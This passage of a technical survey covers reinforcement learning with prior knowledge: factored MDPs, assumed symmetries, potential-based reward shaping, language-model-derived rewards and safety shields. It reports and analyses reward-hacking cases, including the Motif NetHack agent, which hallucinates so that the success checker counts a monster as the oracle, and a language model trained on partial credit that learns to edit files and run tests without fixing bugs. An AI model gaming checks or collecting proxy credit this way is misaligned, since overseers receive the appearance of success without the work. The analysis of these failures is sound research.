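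Now suppose that each machine's next condition depends only on the action, its own present condition and that of one neighbour. Each machine then has two "parents" with four combined settings, so it needs 4 × 5 = 20 numbers, and the whole factory needs 200. Formally, the transition probability is a product:

$$P(s' \mid s, a) = \prod_{j=1}^{10} P_j\big(s'_j \mid \text{parents of } j,\; a\big)$$

An MDP of this kind whose reward likewise splits into a sum of parts is called a factored MDP. The product also requires the machines to change independently, given the current state and action. A power cut that stops several machines at once would violate this requirement, even if the designer had chosen every parent correctly.

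Osband and Van Roy (2014), in *Near-optimal Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs*, show how much the structure can save. They measure regret, the total reward that an agent loses by not following the best policy from the start. One of their algorithms, posterior sampling, begins each episode by drawing one possible MDP at random, in proportion to how probable the data so far make it. The agent follows the best policy for that MDP until the episode ends. In the simplest case, where every variable has $K$ possible values and $\zeta$ parents, the expected regret after $T$ steps is at most

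$$15\, m\, \tau \sqrt{J K T \log(2 m J T)}, \qquad J = K^{\zeta}$$

where $m$ is the number of variables and $\tau$ the length of an episode. The number of states, $K^m$, does not appear.

For the factory, the more general form of the bound grows as $10\sqrt{20 \times 2 \times T}$, or about $63\sqrt{T}$. The standard bound without structure grows as $1{,}024\sqrt{5T}$, or about $2{,}290\sqrt{T}$. These figures leave out constants, logarithms and a factor for how well connected the states are. Since regret per step shrinks as $1/\sqrt{T}$, the structured learner would need about 1/1,300 as many steps to guarantee the same average loss.

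Comparing two upper bounds can exaggerate a gain, because the learner without structure may do better than its bound. No general algorithm can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than about $\sqrt{SAT}$, where $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions. For ten machines, this is $72\sqrt{T}$, hardly more than the factored bound of $63\sqrt{T}$, so the proof establishes little benefit from structure in small problems. For twenty machines, the figures are $2{,}290\sqrt{T}$ and $126\sqrt{T}$, which shows a large benefit in larger problems.

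Osband and Van Roy assume that the designer knows every parent of every variable and that the agent observes each part of the reward separately. They also assume a planner that can find a nearly optimal policy for any factored MDP, although planning can take exponential time in the worst case. Their result bounds the experience an agent needs but not the computing time. The posterior-sampling bound holds on average over MDPs drawn from the designer's prior. A second algorithm, which plans for the most favourable MDP that fits the data, has a bound that holds with high probability for any MDP with the assumed structure.

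A designer who is unsure whether to include a parent should usually include it, because an unnecessary parent only increases the experience needed, while a missing one can cause errors that more data will not correct. Suppose a machine fails with probability 0.1 normally and 0.9 when a distant machine is broken. If the designer omits this link and the distant machine is broken half the time, the estimated failure probability settles at 0.5, which is wrong in both situations. Adding one unnecessary binary parent for every machine would raise the count from 200 to 400, still far below five million.

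### When the symmetry is wrong

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance*, analyse errors in assumed symmetries. For example, a program that recognises handwritten digits might give an image the same label when it is turned upside down. This symmetry is correct for 0, which still looks like a 0, but incorrect for 6, which becomes a 9. For 4 it is extrinsic, meaning that the turned image never occurs in the data. One task can contain all three cases, so a designer has to ask which inputs a symmetry holds for.

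An incorrect symmetry causes errors that no amount of training can remove. Let $f$ be the true labelling, $p$ the probability density of the inputs and $Gx$ the set of all transformed versions of $x$. An invariant classifier must give every member of $Gx$ the same label $y$, so its smallest possible error on that set is

$$k(Gx) = \min_y \int_{Gx} p(z)\, \mathbb{1}\big[f(z) \ne y\big]\, dz$$

The total error is at least the sum, or integral, of $k$ over all such sets. Suppose sixes make up 12% of the images and nines 8%, and turning any six upside down gives a nine, with the same ratio of sixes to nines for every shape. An invariant classifier does best by calling them all sixes, which misclassifies the nines, or 8% of images. Wang and colleagues prove that a sufficiently flexible invariant network can reach this limit but not go below it.

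The theory covers classification and regression, and its results do not translate directly into lost reward. When the cart is at rest in the middle of the track and the pole is upright, the state is its own mirror image, so an equivariant policy must push left and right with equal probability. If the track slopes, one push is usually better. A wrong push loses little reward if the next push can correct it, but it may end the attempt if the cart is beside a drop. The share of states with a wrong action does not reflect this difference.

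A wrong symmetry can also undermine a safety test. An exactly equivariant pole-balancing policy mirrors its actions when the pole leans the other way, so an inspector who has tested it on right-leaning poles knows what it will do with left-leaning ones. Knowing the actions predicts the outcome only if the track is symmetrical too. On a sloping track, the mirrored actions could fail even though every test with right-leaning poles succeeded.

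*The Surprising Effectiveness of Equivariant Models in Domains with Latent Symmetry* (2022) reported benefits from extrinsic symmetry, but the 2023 analysis shows that it can also do harm. Although the constraint never contradicts a label in this case, it still restricts which functions a network of a given size can represent. *On Uncertainty Calibration for Equivariant Functions* (2025) uses the same three categories to study whether a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy.

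A designer who suspects that a symmetry is only approximate can enforce it less strictly. The averaging formula splits any weight matrix into a symmetric part, $S(W)$, and a remainder, $W - S(W)$. In the cart-pole example, the weights −1 and 3 split into −2 and 2 plus a remainder of 1 and 1. Penalising the remainder, rather than forcing it to zero, lets the network learn the effect of a slope if the data support it. This turns the symmetry into a preference, like the robotic priors, but the designer must choose how strong to make the penalty.

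Van der Pol and colleagues tried another compromise in *Pong*, a network with symmetric early layers and ordinary later ones. It learned faster than the same design with ordinary early layers. For images, a designer can also add rotated copies only where rotation doesn't change the label, for example turning 0s upside down but not 6s.

Some methods try to discover the symmetry from data instead of relying on the designer to know it. This is hard in general. Van der Pol and colleagues note that finding all the exact symmetries of an MDP is as hard as graph isomorphism, the problem of deciding whether two graphs are the same apart from how their nodes are labelled, even when every transition probability is known. Learning a symmetry also takes data, so a learned symmetry cannot help much at the start of training, when a designer's knowledge is most useful.

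### Whether built-in structure still pays with more data

A small calculation shows why the value of an approximate symmetry depends on the amount of data. Suppose an action is worth 5.1 in one state and its mirror image is worth 4.9 in the mirrored state. The agent tries each $n$ times, and the returns vary with a standard deviation of 1. Separate averages have an expected squared error of $1/n$. If the agent assumes that the two values are equal and pools the data, the error from chance is halved, but the estimate is always off by 0.1:

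| Attempts in each state | Squared error, separate | Squared error, pooled |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.100 | 0.060 |
| 50 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| 1,000 | 0.0010 | 0.0105 |

The false assumption reduces the error up to 50 attempts and increases it after that. After 1,000 attempts, it makes the error about ten times larger. If the two values had been equal, pooling would have halved the error at every stage, but after 1,000 attempts that would be a reduction of only 0.0005. More data therefore increases the harm from a wrong assumption and reduces the benefit of a correct one.

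Agents for Atari video games commonly rely on components that people set by hand, such as a rule that clips large rewards. In *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hessel and colleagues (2019) replaced several of these with components that adapt during training. On the Atari games, the adaptive versions did worse in some cases and better in others. When the researchers moved the original and adaptive agents to different control tasks without further tuning, the adaptive agent did better on many of them.

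This is good evidence against carrying hand-set choices from one domain to another. It is weaker evidence against using symmetries, because the mirror symmetry of a level track is a fact about the task, while reward clipping is a practical choice that suited certain games. Still, a network built for cart-pole's symmetry has no general advantage on tasks without it, and someone has to identify the right symmetry for each new task.

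The symmetry experiments do not show how long the advantage lasts. Van der Pol and colleagues trained for only 15 million frames of *Pong*, to show the early difference, though they give 50 to 200 million as typical. An ordinary network might catch up with more training, which is easy to provide in a computer game. On a physical robot, each attempt takes time and wears out the equipment, so a method that learns from fewer attempts can be worth using even if its advantage would eventually disappear.

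## Prior knowledge in rewards and exploration

Built-in symmetry cannot help an agent that never receives a reward. For long tasks, designers therefore often add smaller rewards for what they take to be progress, which is called reward shaping. This is easy to do, but it changes the problem the agent solves. For example, the taxi could earn more reward by waiting near passengers than by carrying them.

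### A bonus the agent can collect for ever

Suppose an agent stands in a corridor, two steps from a goal. Reaching the goal earns 1 point and ends the attempt, and the discount factor is 0.9. Walking straight there has a return of 0.9, because the point arrives on the second step. To speed up learning, the designer adds a bonus of 1 for every step that brings the agent closer. The same walk now earns 1 on the first step and 2 on the second, for a return of 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8.

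But the agent can also step forward, step back and repeat. Stepping back costs nothing, so it collects the bonus on every other step:

$$1 + 0.9^2 + 0.9^4 + \dots = \frac{1}{1 - 0.81} \approx 5.26$$

The best policy for the altered problem never reaches the goal. Randløv and Alstrøm had the same difficulty in 1998, when they trained an agent to ride a bicycle. They rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal and did not penalise it for riding away, and it rode in circles around the starting point (quoted in Klassen's 2016 slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*).

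### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that avoids this. The designer gives every state a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, which is higher for states that seem better. The bonus for moving from $s$ to $s'$ is

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

If the potential in the corridor is minus the distance to the goal, the first step forward earns a bonus of 0.9 × (−1) + 2 = 1.1, and the step into the goal earns a bonus of 1. A step back from one square away to two now brings a penalty of 0.8.

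| Reward | Return from walking to the goal | Return from walking back and forth |
|---|---|---|
| Goal only | 0.9 | 0 |
| Goal, plus 1 for each step closer | 2.8 | 5.26 |
| Goal, plus potential-based bonus | 2.9 | 2.0 |

Both policies gain exactly 2 points from the potential-based bonus. The reason is that the bonuses along any route form a telescoping sum, in which the potentials of all the states in between cancel:

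$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1} \gamma^t \big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^N \Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The goal has potential 0, and if the agent never stops, $\gamma^N$ shrinks to zero. Only $-\Phi(s_0) = 2$ remains, whatever the agent does.

The general proof subtracts $\Phi(s)$ from both sides of the equation that defines the best action-values. This gives the corresponding equation for the shaped problem, whose solution is therefore $Q^*(s,a) - \Phi(s)$. Every action in a state loses the same amount, so the best action stays the best. The values of any other policy shift by the same amount, so a nearly optimal policy for the shaped problem is nearly optimal for the original too. Ng and colleagues also proved that, unless the designer knows more about the MDP, any other change to the rewards may alter the best policy, apart from multiplying them all by a positive number.

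The theorem requires the bonus to use the same $\gamma$ as the return and, if $\gamma = 1$, every policy to eventually reach an end state. It also requires the potential to be zero wherever an attempt ends, which is easy to overlook. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with two end states, one worth 0 points with a potential of 1,000 and the other worth 100 points with a potential of 10. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the potentials add 900 to the first and 9 to the second, so the agent prefers the first. Setting both potentials to zero corrects this. The potential must also be zero when a time limit ends an attempt. In the corridor, an agent that is 20 steps from the goal when it makes its last move therefore gets a bonus of 20 for that move, whichever way it goes.

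### A harmless bonus may still not help

The theorem concerns the best policy of the shaped problem but does not address how long an agent needs to find it. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes this distinction and finds only partial analyses of how shaping speeds up learning. One, by Laud and DeJong, looks at the number of decisions between an action and an informative reward. If shaping makes this number small, the learning time depends on the size of a critical region instead of the whole MDP.

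Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner given potential-based bonuses makes the same updates as one that gets no bonuses but has the potential added to its initial action-values. A potential is therefore a first guess at the values. This explains why a bad potential can slow learning, since the agent has to unlearn it, but does no permanent harm in theory.

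The best potential would be $V^*$ itself, so designers try to approximate it. For a grid in which each move succeeds with probability 0.8, Ng and colleagues set the potential to minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. In a second grid, the agent had to collect four flags in order and then reach the goal. After it had reached $n$ of these five targets, they set the potential to $-(5 - n - 0.5)\,t/5$, where $t$ is the approximate number of steps in the direct route to the goal. With two flags collected and $t = 40$, the potential is −20.

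Even a perfect potential does not guarantee fast learning, which also depends on the initial action-values. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, used $V^*$ as the potential on a 25 by 25 grid. The best action in each state then has a shaped reward of zero, and every other action has a negative one. Q-learning converged quickly when all action-values started at 0, but had not converged after 100,000 steps when they started at 1 or −1. If the starting values are too high, trying even the best action lowers its estimated value, so the agent keeps trying the others. If they are too low, the first action tried can end up with a higher estimate than the untried ones, so the agent repeats it.

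A potential based on distance has a related flaw in longer corridors, where it can reward steps away from the goal. At 20 steps from the goal, with $\gamma = 0.9$, a step backwards earns 0.9 × (−21) + 20 = 1.1. A step forwards earns more, 2.9, but an agent whose values start at zero and that steps backwards first will see a gain and may do it again. In this example, a step backwards earns a positive reward from every state more than nine steps from the goal.

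Müller and Kudenko suggest adding a constant to the potential of every state except the end states, which shifts the bonus for every move that doesn't end the attempt by the same amount. This can compensate for a poor choice of starting action-values, but it also changes the bonus for the last move. If each step loses 1 point, the action-values start at zero and $\gamma = 0.99$, the right constant is −100. The last move then earns an extra 100 points, even if it ends the attempt in failure. The discounted bonuses over a whole attempt still add up to the same total whatever the agent does, but the agent may first learn to reach any end state, including a failure.

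### Using an estimate of value to limit exploration

Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022), in *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, proved that a rough estimate of value can reduce the experience an agent needs. They started from UCBVI and did not use a potential. UCBVI learns the transition probabilities and plans with them, adding a bonus to actions it has rarely tried. Without other knowledge, such an algorithm may have to visit every state, because a large reward could be anywhere.

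The designer supplies an estimate $\tilde V(s)$ for every state and a factor $\beta \ge 1$ such that

$$V^*(s) \le \beta\,\tilde V(s)$$

The right-hand side is an upper bound on the state's value. The new algorithm, UCBVI-Shaped, caps its value estimate for each state at this bound. It also makes the exploration bonus proportional to $\tilde V$, so the agent spends less effort exploring states from which it can gain little.

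Suppose the agent starts between the two wings of a maze, and the best return through the right wing is 10. If the designer values the entrance of the left wing at 3 and $\beta$ is 1.5, its ceiling is 1.5 × 3 = 4.5. After a few visits, the agent stops going left and never explores the rest of that wing. If the designer values the entrance at 8, the ceiling is 1.5 × 8 = 12 and the agent has to explore further. So the accuracy needed depends on how much worse the alternatives are. With $\beta = 1.5$, even a perfect estimate rules out only wings worth less than 10/1.5, or about 6.7.

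An estimate that is too low can do lasting damage, whereas one that is too high wastes time. If the designer values the right wing at 5 when it is worth 10, its ceiling is 7.5. A left wing worth 8, with a ceiling above 8, then looks better however long the agent trains. Potential-based shaping avoids this problem because more experience can correct a wrong potential.

Let $P$ be the set of states that the agent can reach only through actions whose ceiling is at least $\Delta$ below the best achievable value, and let $B$ be the set of such actions at the edge of that region. With high probability, and leaving out constants and a logarithm in the first term, the regret after $T$ episodes is at most of the order

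$$H \beta \tilde V_{\max} \sqrt{|S \setminus P|\,|A|\,T} \;+\; C \log T$$

$$C = \beta^2 \tilde V_{\max}^2 \sqrt{H|B|}\; \min\left(\frac{\sqrt{|S||A|}}{\Delta},\; \frac{\beta \tilde V_{\max}\sqrt{H|B|}}{\Delta^2}\right)$$

where $H$ is the length of an episode. The first term dominates in the long run and does not count the states in $P$. If $P$ contains 99% of the states, this term is ten times smaller, and the agent can guarantee the same average loss after about a hundredth of the episodes. The standard bound has $H^2$ in place of $H\beta\tilde V_{\max}$, so there is a further gain if $\beta\tilde V_{\max}$ is below $H$. But $C$ can be very large when $\Delta$ is small, which means that near-misses are expensive to rule out.

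In tests on three small mazes, UCBVI-Shaped had lower regret than UCBVI. The gain was largest in a corridor with a goal at one end and many useless squares at the other, and small in a corridor with only one direction to explore. On an open grid, a less accurate estimate of $V^*$ made little difference unless it was very poor, but it slowed learning considerably in the corridors, where few paths lead to the goal. Gupta and colleagues made their estimates by randomly rescaling the true $V^*$, which a designer would not have. The algorithm was also given the reward function, so it had to learn only the transitions. A version that chose among several values of $\beta$ during training did about as well as the version given $\beta$ in advance, except when the estimate was poor.

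*Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) calculates how much an exploration bonus and a shaping reward can together reduce the number of samples needed for a simple task, whose size depends on two numbers, $n_1$ and $n_2$. With the task's own reward alone, the expected number of samples is at least $2^{n_1} - 1$. An exploration bonus reduces it to $n_1(n_1 + n_2 + 2)$, and adding a shaping reward reduces it to at most $n_1 + n_2 + 2$. If both numbers are 20, the three figures are about a million, 840 and 42. The shaping reward here is unusually good, because it identifies the best actions as soon as the agent succeeds once.

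### Rewards from game manuals

All these methods need someone to assign numbers to the states. *Read and Reap the Rewards* (Wu, Fan and colleagues, 2023) instead took knowledge from the instruction manuals of Atari games. One language model picked out passages that answered questions such as what happens when the player hits a ghost. A second model used these passages to answer yes or no to whether the player should hit a ghost to win. During play, the agent gained 5 points whenever it touched an object marked "yes" and lost 5 whenever it touched one marked "no".

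They tested this on three games, modified to withhold the score until the end. With R2D1, one of four algorithms they tried, the manual raised the average score over three runs from −23 to −2.2 in *Tennis*, from 1,999 to 3,001 in *Ms. Pac-Man* and from 2 to 10 in *Breakout*. The other algorithms mostly improved too, although the paper gives two incompatible *Breakout* scores for one of them, 14 and −4.5.

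With the usual frequent rewards, the manual did not raise final scores, though Wu and colleagues report that it sped up training. The largest speed-up was 112-fold, in *Breakout*, but the paper's text and table are inconsistent about whether the game withheld the score in that test. If it did, the agent used for comparison had learned almost nothing. In the three games, the program also relied on object positions read from the game's memory. In *Skiing*, it had to find the objects in the image and sometimes missed a flag or confused the skier with a tree, but the agent still scored 60% better than random play.

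The agent learned from the text only whether each kind of object is good or bad to touch. A few lines from Wikipedia produced the same scores as the official manuals because the answers agreed. A fixed answer is also sometimes wrong. In *Ms. Pac-Man*, the player can eat ghosts for points after swallowing an energy pill, but the agent would still lose 5 for touching one. Since the bonus is not potential-based, it could also have the same effect as in the corridor. If hitting the ball in *Tennis* earns 5 points each time, an endless rally is worth more than winning. Wu and colleagues do not report whether any agent learned to prolong rallies.

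### A language model's preferences in NetHack

Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Motif*, obtained a richer reward from a language model's general knowledge. They trained agents to play NetHack, a difficult game in which the player explores a dungeon that is different every time. The game often displays a short message, such as "The door opens." The researchers showed pairs of messages to Llama 2, a model with 70 billion parameters, and asked which was the better sign. They then trained a small network $r$ to give each message a score that fitted these preferences:

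$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \frac{e^{r(a)}}{e^{r(a)} + e^{r(b)}}$$

A message that scores 1 point more than another should be preferred in about 73% of comparisons between the two. The agent received the scores as rewards and played the game without the language model. To discourage loops, Klissarov and colleagues divided each reward by a power of the number of times the message had appeared in the episode. If that power is 1, the agent earns about 2.9 times the first reward from ten appearances of the same message, instead of ten times.

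An agent trained only on these rewards achieved a higher game score than one trained on the score itself, and an agent trained on both did better still. It also made progress on tasks that require reaching the third or fourth level of the dungeon, where agents without Motif never succeeded. This is probably because the language model favoured events that tend to come before a discovery, such as a door opening, so the agent was rewarded before it made the discovery. Larger versions of Llama 2 produced better agents. Prompts that favoured gold led the agent to collect 106% more of it, and prompts that favoured combat led it to kill 150% more monsters.

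In the hardest task, the agent had to find a character called the oracle, deep in the dungeon. With both rewards, it was recorded as succeeding in about 30% of attempts, and no earlier method had made real progress without human demonstrations. But the agent hardly ever left the first level. It had learned to kill a yellow mold and eat the corpse, which causes hallucinations. It then stayed near a monster without attacking until the monster looked like the oracle, and the program that checks for success counted this as finding the oracle.

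Klissarov and colleagues call this misalignment by composition, because neither reward led to the behaviour alone. The task's own reward had the loophole, and the language model's reward trained the agent to survive long enough to exploit it. Potential-based shaping would not have removed the loophole, since it preserves the best policy for the original reward, even one that exploits the loophole. When the researchers reworded the prompt without changing its meaning much, the agent went down the dungeon and looked for the real oracle. On easier tasks, a designer might never notice how much the wording matters.

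### Reward code and wrong advice

A language model can also write the reward function as a program. In *Eureka* (2023), the model receives a task description and the environment's source code, and writes several candidate rewards. The system trains an agent on each candidate, measures how well the agent does the task, and gives the best candidate and its results back to the model for another round. Five rounds of 16 candidates would take 80 training runs, all of which should count in a comparison of sample efficiency. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) proposes finding and fixing the fault in a failed reward, which takes fewer attempts than a broad search.

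Most hand-written bonuses are not potential-based. A typical one gives 0.2 points for picking up a key. If the agent can drop the key and pick it up again, and each action takes one step, it can earn a discounted total of about 10 points by repeating this with $\gamma = 0.99$, compared with at most 1 for reaching a typical goal.

In *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026) use a language model's judgement as a potential for reward shaping. The model divides a task into subgoals, such as getting a key and opening a door, and scores each state from 0 to 1 by how close it is to completing the current subgoal. They claim that these scores can be arbitrarily wrong without changing the best policy. They tested four sets of potentials, some up to 20 times as large as the reward, on a problem with three states, and the best policy stayed the same. They do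 not claim that the method speeds up learning.

The guarantee is weaker than they claim because their bonus, $\gamma\Phi(s', g) - \Phi(s, g)$, uses the same subgoal $g$ in both terms. When the agent moves on to a new subgoal, the next bonus subtracts a different potential, so the sum no longer telescopes. If the potential was 1 for the old subgoal and is 0 for the new one, the agent keeps about 1 point for completing the old subgoal, even if it was useless. In their test of a language model on 20 grid tasks, plans had eight subgoals on average, and about five matched nothing in the correct plan. Using the new subgoal in the first term would fix this.

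Their proof also ignores the potential of the end state, which Grześ had shown to matter. In their three-state problem, a potential of −20 in the end state and 0 elsewhere would make finishing worth −15.3, while waiting for ever is worth −1.

Another precaution is to limit the size of the bonus. *Ask the Expert* (2026) describes an agent that learns to defend a computer network and earns a bonus for following a language model's recommendations. A wrong recommendation can add only a fixed amount to any single reward, but a bonus of 0.1 on every step adds up to a discounted total of 10 when $\gamma = 0.99$. The more important precaution is therefore that the recommendations expire after a set number of training batches, leaving only weak default bonuses.

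Shaping can also provide a training signal without teaching the task. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a language model with 14 billion parameters that was trained to repair software by trial and error. Because every attempt failed at first, the trainers added partial credit for editing a file, running the tests and producing a change to the code. The model then learned to edit more files and run more tests without fixing the bugs. Similarly, according to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a robot rewarded for staying close to reference movements may learn to match them instead of doing the task.

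*Reinforcement Learning from LLM-Generated (Suboptimal) Demonstrations* (2026) measured how long the harm from bad advice lasts. The advice was a starting policy and did not change the agent's rewards. The researchers wrote policies of three qualities by hand, to match the range they had seen from language models. The worst policy reacted only to the square ahead and might try to open a door before fetching the key. On two simple grid tasks, agents with good and bad advice reached similar returns within a million steps. On a third task, which requires completing several subgoals in order, the agent with the worst advice had a return of almost zero for half a million steps, then levelled off at about 0.1. Agents with better advice started at 0.3 to 0.4 and kept improving.

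## Safety rules that limit which actions can be taken

A designer can limit the trained policy's expected cost, or use a shield to block dangerous actions as they come up, instead of penalising unacceptable outcomes in the reward. The shield is a separate program that enforces the rule, so the agent, unlike a language model trained on written rules, doesn't have to learn it.

### Limits on average cost

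A common way to solve a constrained MDP turns the limit $b$ on expected cost into a penalty and adjusts the size of the penalty during training:

$$\max_\pi \min_{\lambda \ge 0}\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] - \lambda\Big(\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\Big] - b\Big)$$

The Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ is the penalty for each unit of cost. Training raises $\lambda$ while the policy's cost is above the limit and lowers it while the cost is below.

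Suppose a forbidden street saves the taxi five moves, each entry has a cost of 1, and the limit $b$ is 0.1. While $\lambda$ is below 5, the taxi gains by entering on every trip. Once $\lambda$ passes 5, the taxi stays out and $\lambda$ starts to fall. The taxi's behaviour and $\lambda$ settle where the taxi enters on about one trip in ten, as the limit allows. But training finds the right value of $\lambda$ only through violations. If $\lambda$ starts at zero and each trip raises it by a hundredth of the cost above $b$, the taxi drives down the street about 556 times before it first prefers another route.

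If the designer knows all the transition probabilities, linear programming can solve a constrained MDP exactly without trial and error, but it does not scale well to large problems.

### How to build a shield

Alshiekh and colleagues introduced shields to reinforcement learning in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2018). They write safety rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events, such as "the robot never enters lava". The shield allows an action only if it leaves the agent a guaranteed way to avoid breaking the rule. Heck, Macák and colleagues call this the classical shield in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026), and restate its two guarantees, that a shielded agent never breaks the rule and that the shield never interferes with an agent that would have obeyed the rule anyway.

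On slippery ground, almost every action has some chance of ending badly, so a classical shield may block nearly all of them. Later shields therefore accept a small risk. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Pranger and Könighofer (2026) describe how their software library, TempestPy, builds these shields.

The designer first writes the safety rule and a model of the environment. The model needs only the features that matter for the rule. In a version of *Pacman*, for example, it can leave out the coins and keep the positions of the player and the ghost. For some rules, the model must also keep track of past events. If a device may use its fast mode at most 20 times, the model's state has to include the number of uses so far.

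The program then calculates the lowest achievable risk $\beta(s)$ for every state, which is the probability of a violation if the agent acts as safely as possible from there on. The risk of an action is the average of this number over the states to which it can lead:

$$\text{risk}(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\beta(s')$$

Suppose "forward" leads with probability 0.9 to a square where $\beta$ is 0.01 and with probability 0.1 to a square where $\beta$ is 0.2. The risk of moving forward is then 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.029. The shield allows this action if the limit is 0.05 but not if it is 0.01. If no action meets the limit, the shield allows only the least risky ones.

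A shield can apply this list before or after the agent chooses an action. Before the choice, it can hide the forbidden actions, which is called masking and requires a learning algorithm that can handle a changing set of actions. After the choice, it can replace a forbidden action with another, such as braking. Replacement works with any algorithm, but Pranger and Könighofer warn that it can bias learning. For example, if the agent chooses "forward" at a cliff edge and the shield brakes, but the program records the result under "forward", the agent learns that driving forward there is harmless.

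One study compared shielded and unshielded agents in two small grid worlds, with five runs for each setting. In the first, the agent slipped towards lava with probability 0.1. The unshielded agent learned to earn a reasonable reward but kept falling in throughout training, while shields with risk limits of 0.01 and 0.001 left only a few violations. In the second, an adversary patrolled the grid and the shield allowed no risk. The shielded agent quickly learned to reach the goal, whereas the unshielded one was caught more and more often and its reward stayed low. Here the safety rule also made learning more efficient, probably because the agent no longer had to discover how to avoid the adversary.

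### Why a limit on each action is not enough

Pranger and Könighofer write that their shield provably enforces the chosen risk limit. This is right when the limit is zero, but with any higher limit, individually acceptable risks can add up to more than it allows.

A robot has three icy patches ahead, each with a 10% chance of causing a fall. It can walk around the first two but has to cross the third. (The numbers come from an example by Heck and colleagues.) Its total risk of falling is 0.10 if it avoids the first two patches, 0.19 if it crosses one of them and 0.271 if it crosses both. With a limit of 0.2, a shield that assumes safe behaviour afterwards calculates a risk of 0.19 at the first patch and allows the crossing. It calculates 0.19 again at the second patch and allows that crossing too, which brings the robot's total risk to 0.271.

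So the right decision at the second patch depends on what the robot did at the first, and a safe shield that permits any useful risk generally needs a memory. Even a perfect memory isn't enough to recover both classical guarantees. Suppose a robot enters Room A or Room B with equal probability, and in either room it can take a safe action or one that certainly causes an accident. The probability of an accident must not exceed 50%. A robot that would cause an accident in only one room, whichever room that is, stays within the limit, but a robot that would cause one in both rooms exceeds it.

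When the robot chooses the dangerous action in Room A, the shield has no information about what the robot would have done in Room B. Blocking the action may interfere with a robot that meets the limit, but allowing the dangerous action in both rooms lets through a robot that doesn't. Heck and colleagues prove that for every limit strictly between 0 and 1 there is a problem like this, in which no shield of their kind can be both safe and free of unnecessary interference.

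Their alternative is a shield that permits as much as it safely can. It starts by allowing only the safest actions, then goes through a log of the agent's attempted choices. It adds each choice to the permitted set if the riskiest behaviour possible under the enlarged set would still meet the limit. In the two-room example, the shield would permit the dangerous action only in the room that came first in the log.

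The table shows results for an agent trained for reward alone, with a limit of 20%. Each cell gives the probability of a violation, followed in brackets by the share of actions the shield allowed. The "per-action" shield limits how far each action's risk may exceed that of the safest action.

| Task | No shield | Classical shield | Per-action shield | Shield built from a log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
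| Corridor with a pit | 12.5% | 0% (2%) | 12.5% (74%) | 12.5% (97%) |
| Power management | 47.9% | 0% (77%) | 47.9% (100%) | 9.7% (91%) |
| Drone, small grid | 24.0% | 0% (21%) | 24.0% (100%) | 20.0% (66%) |
| Drone, large grid | 91.2% | 0% (16%) | 13.9% (92%) | 20.0% (74%) |

The per-action shield had no effect on two tasks where the agent exceeded the limit. On the large grid it did better than the new shield on both measures, but nothing guaranteed that in advance. The share of allowed actions is only a rough measure of a shield's usefulness, since a single blocked action may be the one that leads to the reward.

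### A risk budget that the agent allocates

Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, get around the problem of the two rooms by asking the agent for more information. They add a number $q$ to the state, the probability of a violation that the agent may still use up. It starts at the overall limit $p$. With every action, the agent also declares how much budget it will have in each possible next state, subject to two conditions:

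$$\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, q(s') \le q(s), \qquad q(s') \ge \beta(s')$$

The average budget cannot grow, and no state may receive less than its lowest achievable risk. (If the agent chooses at random between actions, the first condition applies to the average over them.)

On the icy route, the robot starts with a budget of 0.2. If it crosses the first patch, it falls with probability 0.1, and a fall counts as 1 against the budget. The remaining budget $q$ must satisfy 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × $q$ ≤ 0.2, so $q$ is at most 0.111. Walking around the second patch needs 0.1, which is within this budget, but crossing it needs 0.19, so the shield doesn't let the robot always cross. The robot may still choose at random between the two, crossing with a probability of up to about 12%, which uses the whole budget. If it walks around the first patch instead, it keeps the full 0.2 and can cross the second.

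In the two-room example, the robot must divide its budget before it knows which room it will enter. It can declare 1 for Room A and 0 for Room B, the reverse, or one half for each. The shield gets information from this declaration that it could not otherwise observe, so the result doesn't contradict the impossibility proof. Every policy that meets the limit has a matching budget allocation, and the best policy under the shield is also the best of all safe policies.

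Every policy the agent follows, during training and afterwards, is guaranteed to have a probability of at most $p$ of reaching an unsafe state in any one episode. With a limit of 1%, a training run of 10,000 episodes can include about 100 violations and still meet the guarantee.

The proof assumes a finite number of states, exact knowledge of the transition probabilities that matter for safety, and a starting state from which the limit is achievable. The program also needs values of $\beta$ that are never below the true risk. The usual iterative calculation starts at zero and rises towards the true risk, so stopping it early would make the shield too lenient. The 2025 paper uses a variant that also computes upper bounds.

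Its experiments covered a streaming device that must ration its fast mode, two grids with bombs, two with a bridge over lava, and *Pacman*, with limits from 0.1% to 5%. The shielded version of PPO stayed safe throughout training and reached a return of about 1, the maximum, on all four bomb and bridge grids. It learned only slightly more slowly than ordinary PPO except on the bridge grids. There, ordinary PPO immediately learned to go straight through the danger, while the shielded agent had to find the longer way across.

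Two algorithms for constrained MDPs, PPO-Lagrangian and CPO, learned to stay within the limits in these tests but earned clearly less reward than the shielded agent. The shield had an advantage in this comparison because it was given exact information about the dangers from the start, while the other two algorithms had to learn about them.

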